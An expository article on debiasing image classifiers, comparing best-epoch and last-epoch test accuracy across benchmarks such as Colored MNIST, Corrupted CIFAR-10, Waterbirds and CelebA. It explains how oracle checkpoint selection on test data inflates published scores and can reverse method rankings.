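# Best-epoch and last-epoch accuracy in debiasing benchmarks, and what the gap between them measures

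## Biased training sets, unbiased test sets and the choice of when to stop

Debiasing an image classifier means training it not to rely on a misleading cue in its training data, such as colour, background or a person's gender. The cue nearly always agrees with the correct label during training, so a network can score well by using the cue alone, but it then fails on images where the two disagree. Researchers therefore score debiasing methods on a test set in which the cue does not help. Accuracy on such a test set can change by many percentage points from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next, so a published score depends on when in training it was measured. Best-epoch accuracy is the highest test accuracy at any point in the run, which a researcher can find only by looking at the test set. Last-epoch accuracy is the test accuracy at the end of a run of fixed length. The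 best-last gap is best-epoch accuracy minus last-epoch accuracy, in percentage points.

### Coloured digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) made Colored MNIST by assigning a different colour to each of the ten digits and colouring the images. In the 98% version, 98% of the training images of each digit have that digit's colour, with small random variations in shade, and the other 2% have one of the other nine colours. In the test set, every digit appears equally often in every colour, so colour does not predict the label. Such a test set is called unbiased. A link that holds in the training data but not in the test data, such as the one between colour and digit, is called a spurious correlation.

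A 0 in the colour of the 0s is a bias-aligned sample, because its misleading cue agrees with its label, whereas a 0 in the colour of the 7s is bias-conflicting. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) report 54,014 bias-aligned and 986 bias-conflicting images in their copy of the 98% version (*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*). That is about a hundred conflicting images per digit, or about eleven for each pairing of a digit with a wrong colour.

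Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss over the training set. The loss is a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Debiasing papers use ERM as the baseline, often under the name "vanilla". An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one moment of training. The average loss can be low even when the model fails on rare kinds of examples. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which 98% of the images show cows on grass. A model that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass reaches 98% accuracy but may miss every cow on a road.

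On Colored MNIST, a classifier that read only colour would get 98% of the training images right and 10% of the unbiased test images, since each digit wears its own colour in one test image out of ten. Real networks do better than that. Nam and colleagues measured 62.29% for ERM. Because a tenth of the unbiased test set is bias-aligned, the score breaks down as

unbiased accuracy = 0.1 × (accuracy on bias-aligned samples) + 0.9 × (accuracy on bias-conflicting samples).

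ERM correctly classifies nearly all the bias-aligned images and 58.13% of the bias-conflicting ones, so the formula gives 62.3%. Nine tenths of the score therefore depends on bias-conflicting images, which make up under 2% of the training set.

With two classes instead of ten, half of an unbiased test set is bias-aligned, and a classifier that uses only the cue scores 50%. This is one reason some papers report accuracy on the bias-conflicting samples alone. Others report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group of test images with the same label and cue (cows on grass, cows on roads and so on).

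### The other benchmarks

Corrupted CIFAR-10 is built the same way from photographs of ten kinds of object, with each class tied to one type of corruption, such as frost, blur or pixelation. Nam and colleagues made two versions with different sets of corruptions.

The task in Waterbirds is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, but the habitat in the background usually indicates the answer. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant called Biased Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training images are bias-aligned and the two classes are equal in size.

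CelebA contains 202,599 face images labelled with 40 attributes. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the misleading cue, since most blond people in the set are women. The test images are not balanced, so Nam and colleagues compute accuracy separately for each combination of hair colour and gender and average the results. Zhao and colleagues use a more severe variant, Biased CelebA, in which 99% of samples are bias-aligned.

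BFFHQ, also a dataset of faces, has age (young or old) as the label and gender as the cue. Only 96 of its 19,200 training images are bias-conflicting. BAR, which Nam and colleagues introduced, contains photographs of six actions, including climbing, fishing and pole vaulting. The 1,941 training images show each action in its typical place, and the 654 test images show it somewhere else. BAR has no labels for the places.

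### Three ways to counter the cue

Learning from Failure (LfF), proposed by Nam and colleagues, starts from the observation that a spurious correlation does harm only when the cue is easier to learn than the label. In the 99% version of Colored MNIST, a network trained to name the digit reached 50.34% on the unbiased test set, while one trained to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, reached 99.97%. When the cue is easier to learn, the loss on bias-aligned samples drops quickly towards zero. The loss on bias-conflicting samples first rises, and starts to fall only once the bias-aligned loss is near zero. A high loss early in training is therefore a hint that a sample is bias-conflicting, and nobody has to label the cue.

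LfF trains two networks side by side on the same batches. The biased model has the job of relying on the cue as heavily as possible. Its loss is the generalised cross-entropy,

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and q is a constant, 0.7 in their experiments. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this multiplies each sample's pull on the weights by p^q. An image that the biased model already gets right with probability 0.9 keeps about 93% of its pull, and an image at 0.1 keeps about 20%. The model goes on practising what it finds easy, which on Colored MNIST is colour.

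For every image the algorithm then computes a weight from the cross-entropy losses of the two networks:

W = L_biased / (L_biased + L_debiased).

Suppose the biased model has a loss of 0.05 on a bias-aligned 0 and the debiased model has a loss of 0.45. The weight W is then 0.1. For a bias-conflicting 0 with losses of 4 and 1, W is 0.8. Nam and colleagues smooth the losses over time to keep the weights steady. The debiased model trains on the ordinary cross-entropy loss multiplied by W, which gives more weight to images that the biased model gets wrong. Only the debiased model makes the final predictions. On the 98% version of Colored MNIST, LfF reached 80.48%, about eighteen points above ERM. The amplified bias is essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy on the 99% version, accuracy fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, no better than ERM, because the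 biased model had partly learned the digits as well.

Plain reweighting is simpler but requires knowing which samples are bias-conflicting. It multiplies the loss of each bias-aligned sample by the ratio of bias-conflicting to bias-aligned samples, so that both groups carry equal total weight. With the counts above, each bias-aligned digit counts about 1/55 as much as a bias-conflicting one. Zhao and colleagues add a constant that can shift the balance toward either group, and they run the method both with true annotations and with their own estimates of which samples are bias-conflicting.

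The method of Lee, Kim and colleagues, known as DFA or DisEnt, addresses the shortage of bias-conflicting samples by creating artificial ones. It trains two encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, using LfF's weights to steer one towards the digit's shape and the other towards its colour. After 10,000 training steps, it starts shuffling the colour features among the images in a batch, which pairs the shape of one digit with the colour of another. They justify this with a small experiment. A network reached 77.97% accuracy when bias-conflicting digits made up only 1% of each batch but came from a varied pool. Accuracy was 67.19% when such digits made up half of each batch but came from a pool a fifth as varied.

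### No obvious moment to stop

In ordinary machine learning, a researcher sets aside part of the training data as a validation set, measures accuracy on it after every epoch, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. This works because the validation set resembles the test set. In debiasing, a validation set drawn at random from the training data is as biased as the rest of that data, so it doesn't resemble the unbiased test set. If accuracy on bias-conflicting digits rises by ten points and accuracy on bias-aligned digits doesn't change, accuracy rises by nine points on the unbiased test set but by only 0.2 points on a validation set that is 98% bias-aligned.

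Accuracy on such a validation set often favours the worse model. The figures that Nam and colleagues report imply that ERM would score about 99% on it. LfF gets 80.67% of the bias-conflicting digits right, and its overall accuracy of 80.48% implies roughly 79% on the bias-aligned ones, so it would score about 79%. Anyone choosing by validation accuracy would therefore pick ERM, which would score twenty points higher.

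In a single training run on Waterbirds, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a period when accuracy on bias-conflicting validation images kept rising while accuracy on bias-aligned ones fell for many epochs before recovering. Mean validation accuracy also dipped, so a researcher who stopped training when it began to fall would have stopped just as the network was unlearning the shortcut.

Looking at the bias-conflicting validation images separately requires knowing which ones they are, but LfF and DFA are meant for unknown bias, where nobody has labelled the cue. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also points out that every bias-conflicting image in a balanced validation set is one fewer to train on. BFFHQ has 96 of them in all. BAR comes with no validation data, so *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*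 (2023) reports results with two substitutes, 20% of the test images and 20% of the training images. The paper calls the training subset the more realistic choice, but that subset contains no bias-conflicting samples.

A fixed number of epochs avoids the validation problem, but someone still has to choose the number. The choice matters when accuracy doesn't level off after rising. Zhao and colleagues found that under plain reweighting on Colored MNIST, accuracy rises sharply in the first few epochs and then declines, so a short schedule and a long one would give the same method different scores.

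### How the best test epoch became the reported one

The remaining option is to score every epoch on the test set and report the highest accuracy. This is called oracle selection because it relies on test labels, which a real user does not have. Zhao and colleagues write that an unbiased validation set is not available under unknown bias, so recent studies "choose to report the best results among epochs", and they cite LfF and DFA as examples. They follow the same rule in their main comparison, but warn that some of the resulting numbers are "excessively optimistic" and give last-epoch results in a separate table.

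In their 2022 study of evaluation, Lee and colleagues list the selection rules of LfF and DFA as "Not specified". The study's first author, Jungsoo Lee, is also the first author of DFA. This listing is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' claim that LfF and DFA reported best-epoch accuracy, because researchers can report it without stating that they do. But only Zhao and colleagues make this claim, and they offer no evidence beyond the citations.

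The LfF paper does not specify whether its accuracies come from the best epoch or the last. Nam and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on Colored MNIST, 200 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, 50 on CelebA and 90 on BAR, and averaged three runs. They mention no validation set and no rule for choosing a checkpoint. On Colored MNIST they used all 60,000 training images for training, and on CelebA they used the official validation split as the test set. The fixed schedules are consistent with reporting either the last epoch or the best one. The README for their code gives the commands for building the data and training, but does not specify which checkpoint to score. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Learning from Failure* (2020), Reviewer 2 asked how the hyperparameters (the settings fixed before training) were chosen and how the validation and test splits were formed, and warned that such choices can indirectly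 introduce knowledge of the bias. The published paper answers in part, stating that q = 0.7 comes from earlier work.

The scores don't settle this either. The paper reports 80.48% for LfF, which lies between the best-epoch accuracy (86.7%) and last-epoch accuracy (75.1%) that Zhao and colleagues got when they reran the method. Lee, Kim and colleagues got 71.03% in their rerun at the same nominal severity. Differences in training settings could explain much of that spread.

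Lee and colleagues report 63.87% for DFA on BFFHQ in their main table, with a standard deviation of 0.31 over three runs. In a later analysis of what the two encoders have learned, they use a model taken "after converging at a certain degree", which reaches 57.40% on the same task. The corresponding figures are 81.73% and 76.08% on the 99% version of Colored MNIST, and 36.49% and 35.63% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. One would expect drops like these if the main table held best-epoch scores and the analysis used a later checkpoint, but they could also come from a different run, so the evidence is only suggestive. In the README for their code, Lee and colleagues list a validation folder beside the test folder for each dataset and acknowledge that the code builds on LfF's, but they don't state the selection rule there either.

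The attribution to DFA is therefore plausible, and the one to LfF is unresolved. Zhao and colleagues themselves state that their main comparison reports best-epoch accuracy.

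## Computing best, last and gap, and what published comparisons show

### From an accuracy curve to three numbers

Before training starts, the researcher fixes the number of epochs, T. Choosing T later, with the test curve in view, would be oracle selection under another name. After each epoch t the researcher scores the current checkpoint on the unbiased test set and records the accuracy, A_t. Scoring does not change the weights, so it costs only computing time. When the run is over,

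best = max(A_1, A_2, …, A_T)

last = A_T

gap = best − last.

The gap is never negative, because the maximum is taken over all tested epochs, including the last. Testing only every tenth epoch can miss the peak, which lowers the best score and the gap but doesn't change the last score. If the score is an error rate, the best value is the minimum, and the gap is last minus best.

On Biased Waterbirds and Biased CelebA, the usual score is the average accuracy over four groups of test images, one for each combination of label and cue. The best-epoch score must average over groups within each epoch before taking the maximum over epochs. If accuracy on landbirds over water peaks at epoch 5 and accuracy on waterbirds over land peaks at epoch 30, averaging the separate peaks would give a score that the model did not reach at any epoch. Best-epoch worst-group accuracy likewise takes the minimum over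 groups at each epoch, then the maximum over epochs.

Two runs of the same method differ, since each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. Researchers therefore repeat the training and average. The order of operations matters here as well, as a made-up example with two runs of four epochs shows (accuracies in per cent):

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Best | Last | Gap |
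|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 76 | 86 | 76 | 10 |
| Run 2 | 66 | 74 | 88 | 74 | 88 | 74 | 14 |
| Average of the two runs' own figures | | | | | 87 | 75 | 12 |
| Figures from the averaged curve | 68 | 80 | 83 | 75 | 83 | 75 | 8 |

Averaging the curves first gives a best score of 83 instead of 87 and a gap of 8 instead of 12, because the two runs peak at different epochs. When one run is at its peak, the averaged curve combines that peak with an epoch where the other is below its best. Averaging first can never overstate the best score or the gap, since each run's accuracy at any epoch is at most that run's best. The two methods agree only if all runs are at their best at the same epoch, so a gap read off a plot of mean accuracy is likely to be too small. The peak of the averaged curve measures the mean accuracy from stopping all runs at one common epoch, chosen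 with the test labels.

Computing the gap for each run also gives the spread of the gap, which can't be determined from the spreads of the best and last scores alone. In the example, the best scores differ by 2 points and the last scores by 2, but the gaps differ by 4 because the run with the higher best score had the lower last score.

### Seven methods under one set-up

Earlier debiasing papers used different networks and training schedules, so Zhao and colleagues reran the main methods with identical configurations, three times each, and tabulated best, last and gap on five benchmarks. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a longer follow-up by the same team, describes the schedules in detail. On Colored MNIST they trained a small network with three hidden layers of 100 units for 200 epochs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 they trained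 ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, for 200 epochs. On Biased Waterbirds and Biased CelebA they trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Besides LfF and DFA, the table covers two methods that use effective bias-conflicting scoring (ECS). ECS estimates which training images are bias-conflicting from the predictions of two deliberately biased networks, averaged over many epochs. ECS+Rew uses these estimates for plain reweighting. ECS+GA, the team's own proposal, uses them for gradient alignment, which keeps readjusting the balance between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples during training. The last three methods, reweighting, gradient alignment and BiasCon, use the true annotations. BiasCon trains a network to give similar features to images that share a label but differ in the cue.

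Each cell below gives best, last and gap. The percentage after a dataset's name is the share of bias-aligned training samples. Because of rounding, the gap occasionally differs by 0.1 from best minus last.

| Method | Colored MNIST (98%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 (98%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 (98%) | Biased Waterbirds (95%) | Biased CelebA (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 86.7 / 75.1 / 11.6 | 50.4 / 49.4 / 1.0 | 49.0 / 47.3 / 1.7 | 80.4 / 76.9 / 3.5 | 84.4 / 61.0 / 23.4 |
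| DFA | 86.9 / 81.2 / 5.8 | 50.0 / 47.9 / 2.1 | 48.7 / 46.0 / 2.7 | 79.5 / 74.5 / 5.0 | 84.3 / 73.2 / 11.0 |
| ECS+Rew | 88.6 / 79.6 / 9.0 | 47.5 / 42.6 / 5.0 | 53.2 / 48.8 / 4.4 | 82.7 / 77.2 / 5.5 | 88.3 / 80.5 / 7.8 |
| ECS+GA | 89.5 / 88.9 / 0.6 | 51.7 / 50.8 / 0.9 | 57.0 / 55.4 / 1.6 | 86.1 / 85.5 / 0.6 | 89.5 / 87.4 / 2.1 |
| Reweighting, true annotations | 87.9 / 79.2 / 8.7 | 48.9 / 45.3 / 3.6 | 53.1 / 47.5 / 5.6 | 86.0 / 78.8 / 7.3 | 90.7 / 82.8 / 7.8 |
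| BiasCon, true annotations | 86.7 / 79.4 / 7.3 | 48.6 / 40.9 / 7.7 | 49.9 / 42.0 / 7.9 | 84.1 / 78.5 / 5.7 | 90.4 / 75.2 / 15.2 |
| GA, true annotations | 89.1 / 88.6 / 0.4 | 52.9 / 49.9 / 2.9 | 56.9 / 55.8 / 1.1 | 87.9 / 87.7 / 0.2 | 92.3 / 91.8 / 0.4 |

On Colored MNIST, the best-epoch scores of all seven methods are within three points of each other, while the last-epoch scores range from 75.1% to 88.9%. The choice of epoch also changes the ranking. ECS+Rew beats DFA by 1.7 points at the best epoch and loses to it by 1.6 points at the last. This reversal is weak evidence on its own, because DFA's last-epoch accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.9 over only three runs, but the reversal is larger when the bias is more severe. With 99% of the training images bias-aligned, ECS+Rew leads DFA by 84.2% to 81.8% at the best epoch and trails by 67.4% to 76.0% at the last. At 99.5%, it leads by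 4.8 points at the best epoch and trails by 7.4 at the last.

On Biased CelebA, LfF and DFA are practically tied at the best epoch, with 84.4% and 84.3%. By the last epoch, LfF has dropped 23.4 points and DFA 11.0, leaving them twelve points apart. On Biased Waterbirds, reweighting with true annotations matches ECS+GA at the best epoch (86.0% against 86.1%) but is almost seven points lower at the last. Gradient alignment with true annotations leads reweighting with the same annotations by 1.9 points at the best epoch and 8.9 at the last.

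The gaps on Corrupted CIFAR-10 are much smaller for LfF and DFA. On both versions, LfF loses less than two points after its peak and DFA less than three, and LfF stays slightly ahead of DFA under either rule. Reweighting loses between 3.6 and 5.6 points, and BiasCon nearly eight. With true annotations, gradient alignment loses 2.9 points on the first version, nearly three times as much as LfF, so it does not always have the smallest gap. LfF's gap ranges from 1.0 to 23.4 points in this table, so a method's gap on one dataset does not carry over to others.

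Errors in the ECS estimates don't seem to cause reweighting's decline. Its gap on Colored MNIST is 9.0 points with estimated annotations and 8.7 with true ones, and its gap on Biased CelebA is 7.8 points with either.

Zhao and colleagues report a standard deviation for each gap, and its size shows that they computed the gap separately for each run. LfF's gap on Biased Waterbirds is 3.5 points with a standard deviation of 3.1, so three runs are barely enough to show that it is meaningfully above zero. That deviation equals the sum of the deviations of the best score (1.1) and the last score (2.0), so the runs that peaked higher also ended lower, as in the made-up example. The gap on Biased CelebA is 23.4 points with a standard deviation of 2.6, so it is clearly above zero.

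The team had a stake in the result because they made the table to support their claim that gradient alignment does not need early stopping. They also chose the training length at which every rival's last-epoch score was measured. Identical configurations are fair in that no method gets a special schedule, but a common schedule can still suit one method better than another.

### Does LfF still beat ordinary training?

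The table above has no row for vanilla training, so it can't show whether a method that loses 11 or 23 points after its peak is still worth using. In the follow-up, Zhao and colleagues include vanilla training in separate full tables of best-epoch and last-epoch scores, at four levels of bias on Colored MNIST and on each version of Corrupted CIFAR-10.

The vanilla figures are a fair baseline only if they come from the same experiments, and they appear to. The follow-up extends the earlier conference paper, describes the same networks, and reports identical scores for LfF, DFA and the other methods. Vanilla training also has a gap between its best and last epochs. Its accuracy falls from 77.4% to 71.0% on Biased CelebA, but only from 73.6% to 73.5% on the 98% version of Colored MNIST.

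A method's lead over vanilla training therefore changes by the difference between the two gaps:

lead at last = lead at best − (method's gap − vanilla's gap).

For LfF on Colored MNIST this gives 13.1 − (11.6 − 0.1) = 1.6 points. On Biased CelebA it gives 7.0 − (23.4 − 6.4) = −10.0 points, so LfF scores seven points higher than no debiasing at the best epoch but ten points lower at the last. Its final accuracy of 61.0% is not far above the 50% that a classifier would get from gender alone.

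The next table gives vanilla training's best and last accuracy, and each method's lead over it at the best epoch and at the last.

| Setting | Vanilla, best / last | LfF's lead | DFA's lead | ECS+Rew's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 95% | 85.7 / 85.3 | +2.5 / −7.3 | +4.1 / −1.7 | +6.1 / +2.4 |
| Colored MNIST, 98% | 73.6 / 73.5 | +13.1 / +1.6 | +13.3 / +7.7 | +15.0 / +6.1 |
| Colored MNIST, 99% | 60.7 / 59.5 | +19.6 / +9.3 | +21.1 / +16.5 | +23.5 / +7.9 |
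| Colored MNIST, 99.5% | 45.4 / 43.2 | +27.8 / +24.6 | +28.7 / +22.5 | +33.5 / +15.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1, 98% | 30.4 / 27.7 | +20.0 / +21.7 | +19.6 / +20.2 | +17.1 / +14.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2, 98% | 27.2 / 25.3 | +21.8 / +22.0 | +21.5 / +20.7 | +26.0 / +23.5 |
| Biased Waterbirds, 95% | 77.1 / 75.7 | +3.3 / +1.2 | +2.4 / −1.2 | +5.6 / +1.5 |
| Biased CelebA, 99% | 77.4 / 71.0 | +7.0 / −10.0 | +6.9 / +2.2 | +10.9 / +9.5 |

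Including the other levels of bias on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the comparison covers fourteen settings. At the best epoch, LfF beats vanilla training in all of them. At the last epoch, it still leads by at least nine points in all eight settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and the two most severe on Colored MNIST. It leads by 1.6 points on Colored MNIST at 98% and by 1.2 points on Biased Waterbirds, where the lead is smaller than LfF's standard deviation of 2.0. It clearly loses in the remaining two settings. DFA also falls behind vanilla training in two settings, though by less than two points in each, and ECS+Rew stays ahead in all fourteen.

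So LfF usually still beats vanilla training, but on Colored MNIST this depends on how strong the bias is. As the share of bias-aligned images rises from 95% to 99.5%, vanilla training's last-epoch accuracy drops from 85.3% to 43.2%, while LfF's drops only from 78.0% to 67.8%. LfF wins under severe bias mostly because vanilla training's accuracy falls so far. When Zhao and colleagues assigned colours at random, leaving no bias to remove, vanilla training reached 97.8% and LfF 95.1%, which is consistent with LfF losing some accuracy when the cue is weak. This is a drawback in a method meant for unknown bias, because its users would not know how severe their bias is. Severity doesn't fully explain the results, though, since LfF does worst on Biased CelebA, where 99% of the samples are bias-aligned.

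On Colored MNIST at 98%, LfF's lead is also smaller than the roughly eighteen points that Nam and colleagues reported. In the rerun, the vanilla baseline is eleven points higher than in the original, and LfF leads by 13.1 points at the best epoch. The lead therefore shrinks by about five points with the change of set-up, and by another 11.5 points from the best epoch to the last.

The verdict on LfF calls for caution because some of its decline could come from longer training. On Colored MNIST and CelebA, the rerun lasted twice as many epochs as the training by Nam and colleagues. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where LfF's gap is small, both teams used 200 epochs. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only weak evidence. LfF's accuracy halfway through the longer runs would show whether the extra epochs contributed to the decline.

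### Texture bias on ImageNet

A large gap can also appear in training without debiasing. The evidence comes from *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2022), which compared methods for reducing texture bias, the tendency of image networks to recognise an object by its surface (fur, say) more than by its outline. Unlike Colored MNIST, the training data are ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no small group of samples marked as bias-conflicting. The bias shows up when the test images lack the usual texture.

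They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, ten times with each method and tested it after every epoch. Their software offers three selection rules. The first uses the epoch with the best test accuracy, which they call "cherry-picking" and include only to show how much selection matters. The second uses the tail average, the mean test accuracy over the last n epochs. The third uses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on ordinary ImageNet validation images.

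For four methods, they published how selection affects accuracy on three test sets. Silhouette shows objects as filled-in shapes, Edge shows only their outlines, and Cue-Conflict combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. SagNet and pAdaIN mix texture statistics from different images inside the network, InfoDrop suppresses neurons that respond to patches with little shape information, and ERM is ordinary training. Each cell gives the best-epoch accuracy, the accuracy under the alternative rule, and the difference.

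| Test set | ERM | SagNet | pAdaIN | InfoDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 50.8 / 47.3 / 3.5 | 48.1 / 43.3 / 4.8 | 48.0 / 43.8 / 4.2 | 51.2 / 47.8 / 3.4 |
| Edge | 32.6 / 22.6 / 10.0 | 32.7 / 25.3 / 7.4 | 29.0 / 22.3 / 6.7 | 31.7 / 19.0 / 12.7 |
| Cue-Conflict | 26.4 / 22.2 / 4.2 | 21.3 / 20.0 / 1.3 | 24.0 / 21.5 / 2.5 | 26.6 / 22.8 / 3.8 |

The paper is inconsistent about what the second figure is. The running text calls it the last score of each run, and the table's caption calls it the score of the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The caption is right. All twelve figures agree to the decimal with the accuracies that Kalischek and colleagues list elsewhere under the validation rule. The differences are therefore not best-last gaps in the strict sense. (The paper also prints InfoDrop's difference on Edge as 11.7, although its two scores are 12.7 apart.)

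The true best-last gaps are probably of similar size, though. Kalischek and colleagues also report the tail average over the last 30 epochs, which should be close to the average last-epoch score if accuracy has levelled off by then. For ERM on Edge, the tail average and the validation rule both give 22.6%, and in the other eleven cells they differ by at most 1.8 points. The best epoch is between 1.6 and 12.8 points higher than the tail average.

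ERM's ten-point gap on Edge is larger than any gap for vanilla training in the fourteen settings of Zhao and colleagues, which ranged from 0.1 to 6.4 points. A method with a ten-point gap on such a test set may lose no more than ordinary training does, so a method's gap should be reported alongside the baseline's. Here too, the choice of checkpoint changes how the methods rank. On Edge, InfoDrop is 2.7 points ahead of pAdaIN at the best epoch but 3.3 points behind at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Results also vary a lot between runs of the same method. ERM's tail average on Edge ranges from 17.9% to 28.9% over the ten runs, which is why the team added significance tests to the comparison.

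### Best and last columns in neighbouring fields

Researchers in two other areas where test accuracy tends to fall late in training were already reporting both numbers. The first is adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny image changes designed to fool it. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) lists the final error, the best error and the difference for four datasets, all measured on images altered in this way, with the final error averaged over the last five epochs. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 8 steps out of 255, the final error was 51.4% and the best 43.2%, a difference of 8.2 points. The differences ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, to 31.8 on ImageNet.

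Rice and colleagues' reanalysis of the TRADES method shows that reporting only one of the numbers can mislead. TRADES had a published error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over basic adversarial training. The reanalysis found that this result came from an earlier checkpoint with the best test performance. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%, close to the basic method's 51.4%. When they chose the basic method's checkpoint the same way as for TRADES, its error was 43.2%. The two methods are nearly level under either rule, so most of the apparent improvement came from the choice of checkpoint.

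The second area is learning from data with some wrong labels. Networks tend to learn the simple patterns first and memorise the wrong labels later, so a long run can end below its peak accuracy. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) sorts the training samples into probably clean and probably mislabelled ones and stops using the labels of the second group. Its results have separate rows for "Best" and "Last" accuracy, for example 96.1% and 95.7% on CIFAR-10.

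Some recent debiasing work also reports two numbers, but the first need not be an oracle score. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) search a vanilla-trained network for a less biased subnetwork. Their method, BISE, learns which neurons or filters to remove and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Where a dataset has an unbiased validation set, they use it to choose among the candidates from this search. They label the result without this selection "last".

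On BiasedMNIST, where the misleading cue is the background colour of the digits, the selected network scores 96.1% and the last one 95.7% when 99% of the training images are bias-aligned. At 99.7%, the scores are 90.8% and 88.3%. The difference is much larger on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the misleading cue is the mention of a sensitive attribute. Worst-group accuracy is 59.6% with vanilla training, 67.9% without selection and 80.4% with it, so selection accounts for more than half of the improvement. On CelebA, the last network is slightly better than the selected one, at 90.1% against 89.7%. A best-last gap cannot be negative, but this difference can, because the checkpoint that scores best on a validation set may not be the best on the test set.

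For Corrupted CIFAR-10, De Moura Matos and colleagues report only last-epoch accuracy. Their method scores 42.8% when 98% of the training images are bias-aligned, against 33.4% for vanilla training. At 99%, it averages 23.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.4, while vanilla training scores 26.9%. The same table lists DFA at 36.49% for the 99% version, but that figure comes from DFA's own paper and may be from the best epoch rather than the last.

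## How much the best test epoch overstates accuracy

A best-epoch score can overstate accuracy for two reasons. The first is chance error. Because a test set is finite, each epoch's score is a little above or below the checkpoint's true accuracy, and the highest score of a run tends to come from an epoch where the error was favourable. The same checkpoint would probably score lower on a fresh test set. The second reason is the oracle advantage. The best checkpoint may really be more accurate than the last one, even on a fresh test set, but finding it required test labels that a user does not have.

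Let a_t be the true accuracy after epoch t, meaning the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar test images, and let e_t be the chance error, so that the observed accuracy is A_t = a_t + e_t. Let b be the epoch with the highest observed accuracy and T the last epoch. A user who trains for the full schedule gets a_T, and the best-epoch score exceeds that by

A_b − a_T = (a_b − a_T) + e_b.

The bracketed term is the oracle advantage, and e_b is the chance error. The best-last gap, A_b − A_T, differs from their sum only by the chance error of the last score, which is zero on average.

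### How large chance error can be

If a checkpoint classifies each of n independent test images correctly with probability p, its observed accuracy has a standard deviation (also called the standard error) of

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 10,000 images and an accuracy of 87%, this is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 10,000) = 0.0034, or 0.34 percentage points.

A run of T epochs gives T such errors, and the largest can raise the best-epoch score. Suppose for now that the errors are independent and normally distributed. Each error is below z standard deviations with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so all T are below z with probability Φ(z)^T. For T = 100, this probability is one half at z = 2.46, so the largest error exceeds 2.46 standard deviations half of the time. Its mean is 2.51 standard deviations. The mean grows slowly with T, from 1.54 for 10 epochs to 2.75 for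 200 and 3.24 for 1,000.

The error at the chosen epoch cannot be larger than the largest error of the run, so σ times this mean is an upper bound on the average chance error in a best-epoch score. The table gives this bound in percentage points for round values of accuracy.

| Test set | Images | Accuracy | Epochs | Standard error | Average chance error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10,000 | 87% | 200 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
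| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 50% | 200 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| BAR | 654 | 60% | 90 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| A single small group | 180 | 80% | 100 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

The last row matters for worst-group accuracy, which can depend on very few images. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) reports that blond men make up only 0.86% of the CelebA training images. A test set with a tenth of CelebA's 202,599 images and the same share of blond men would contain about 174 images of them.

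### Why the true figure is usually lower

Errors at different epochs are not independent, because every checkpoint is tested on the same images. If the test set has unusually many badly written digits, all the scores will be a little low. Suppose the errors at any two epochs have correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a part common to all epochs, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to the epoch, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part moves the whole curve up or down and averages zero. Taking the maximum inflates only the specific part, so for 100 epochs the expected excess is 2.5σ√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 makes the excess half what it would be with independent errors.

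Even different networks tend to misclassify the same images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to modern designs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. The mistakes of successive checkpoints of a single network should usually be more correlated than that.

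Vanilla training on Colored MNIST suggests that sampling errors in test accuracy can be very highly correlated across epochs. At 73.5% accuracy, independent errors across 200 epochs would produce a gap of about 1.2 points between best-epoch and last-epoch accuracy, even if true accuracy never changed. Zhao's team measured a gap of only 0.1 points.

Real changes in accuracy make the bound even looser. If accuracy peaks at epoch 10 and then falls by ten points, only the few epochs near the peak could give the best score.

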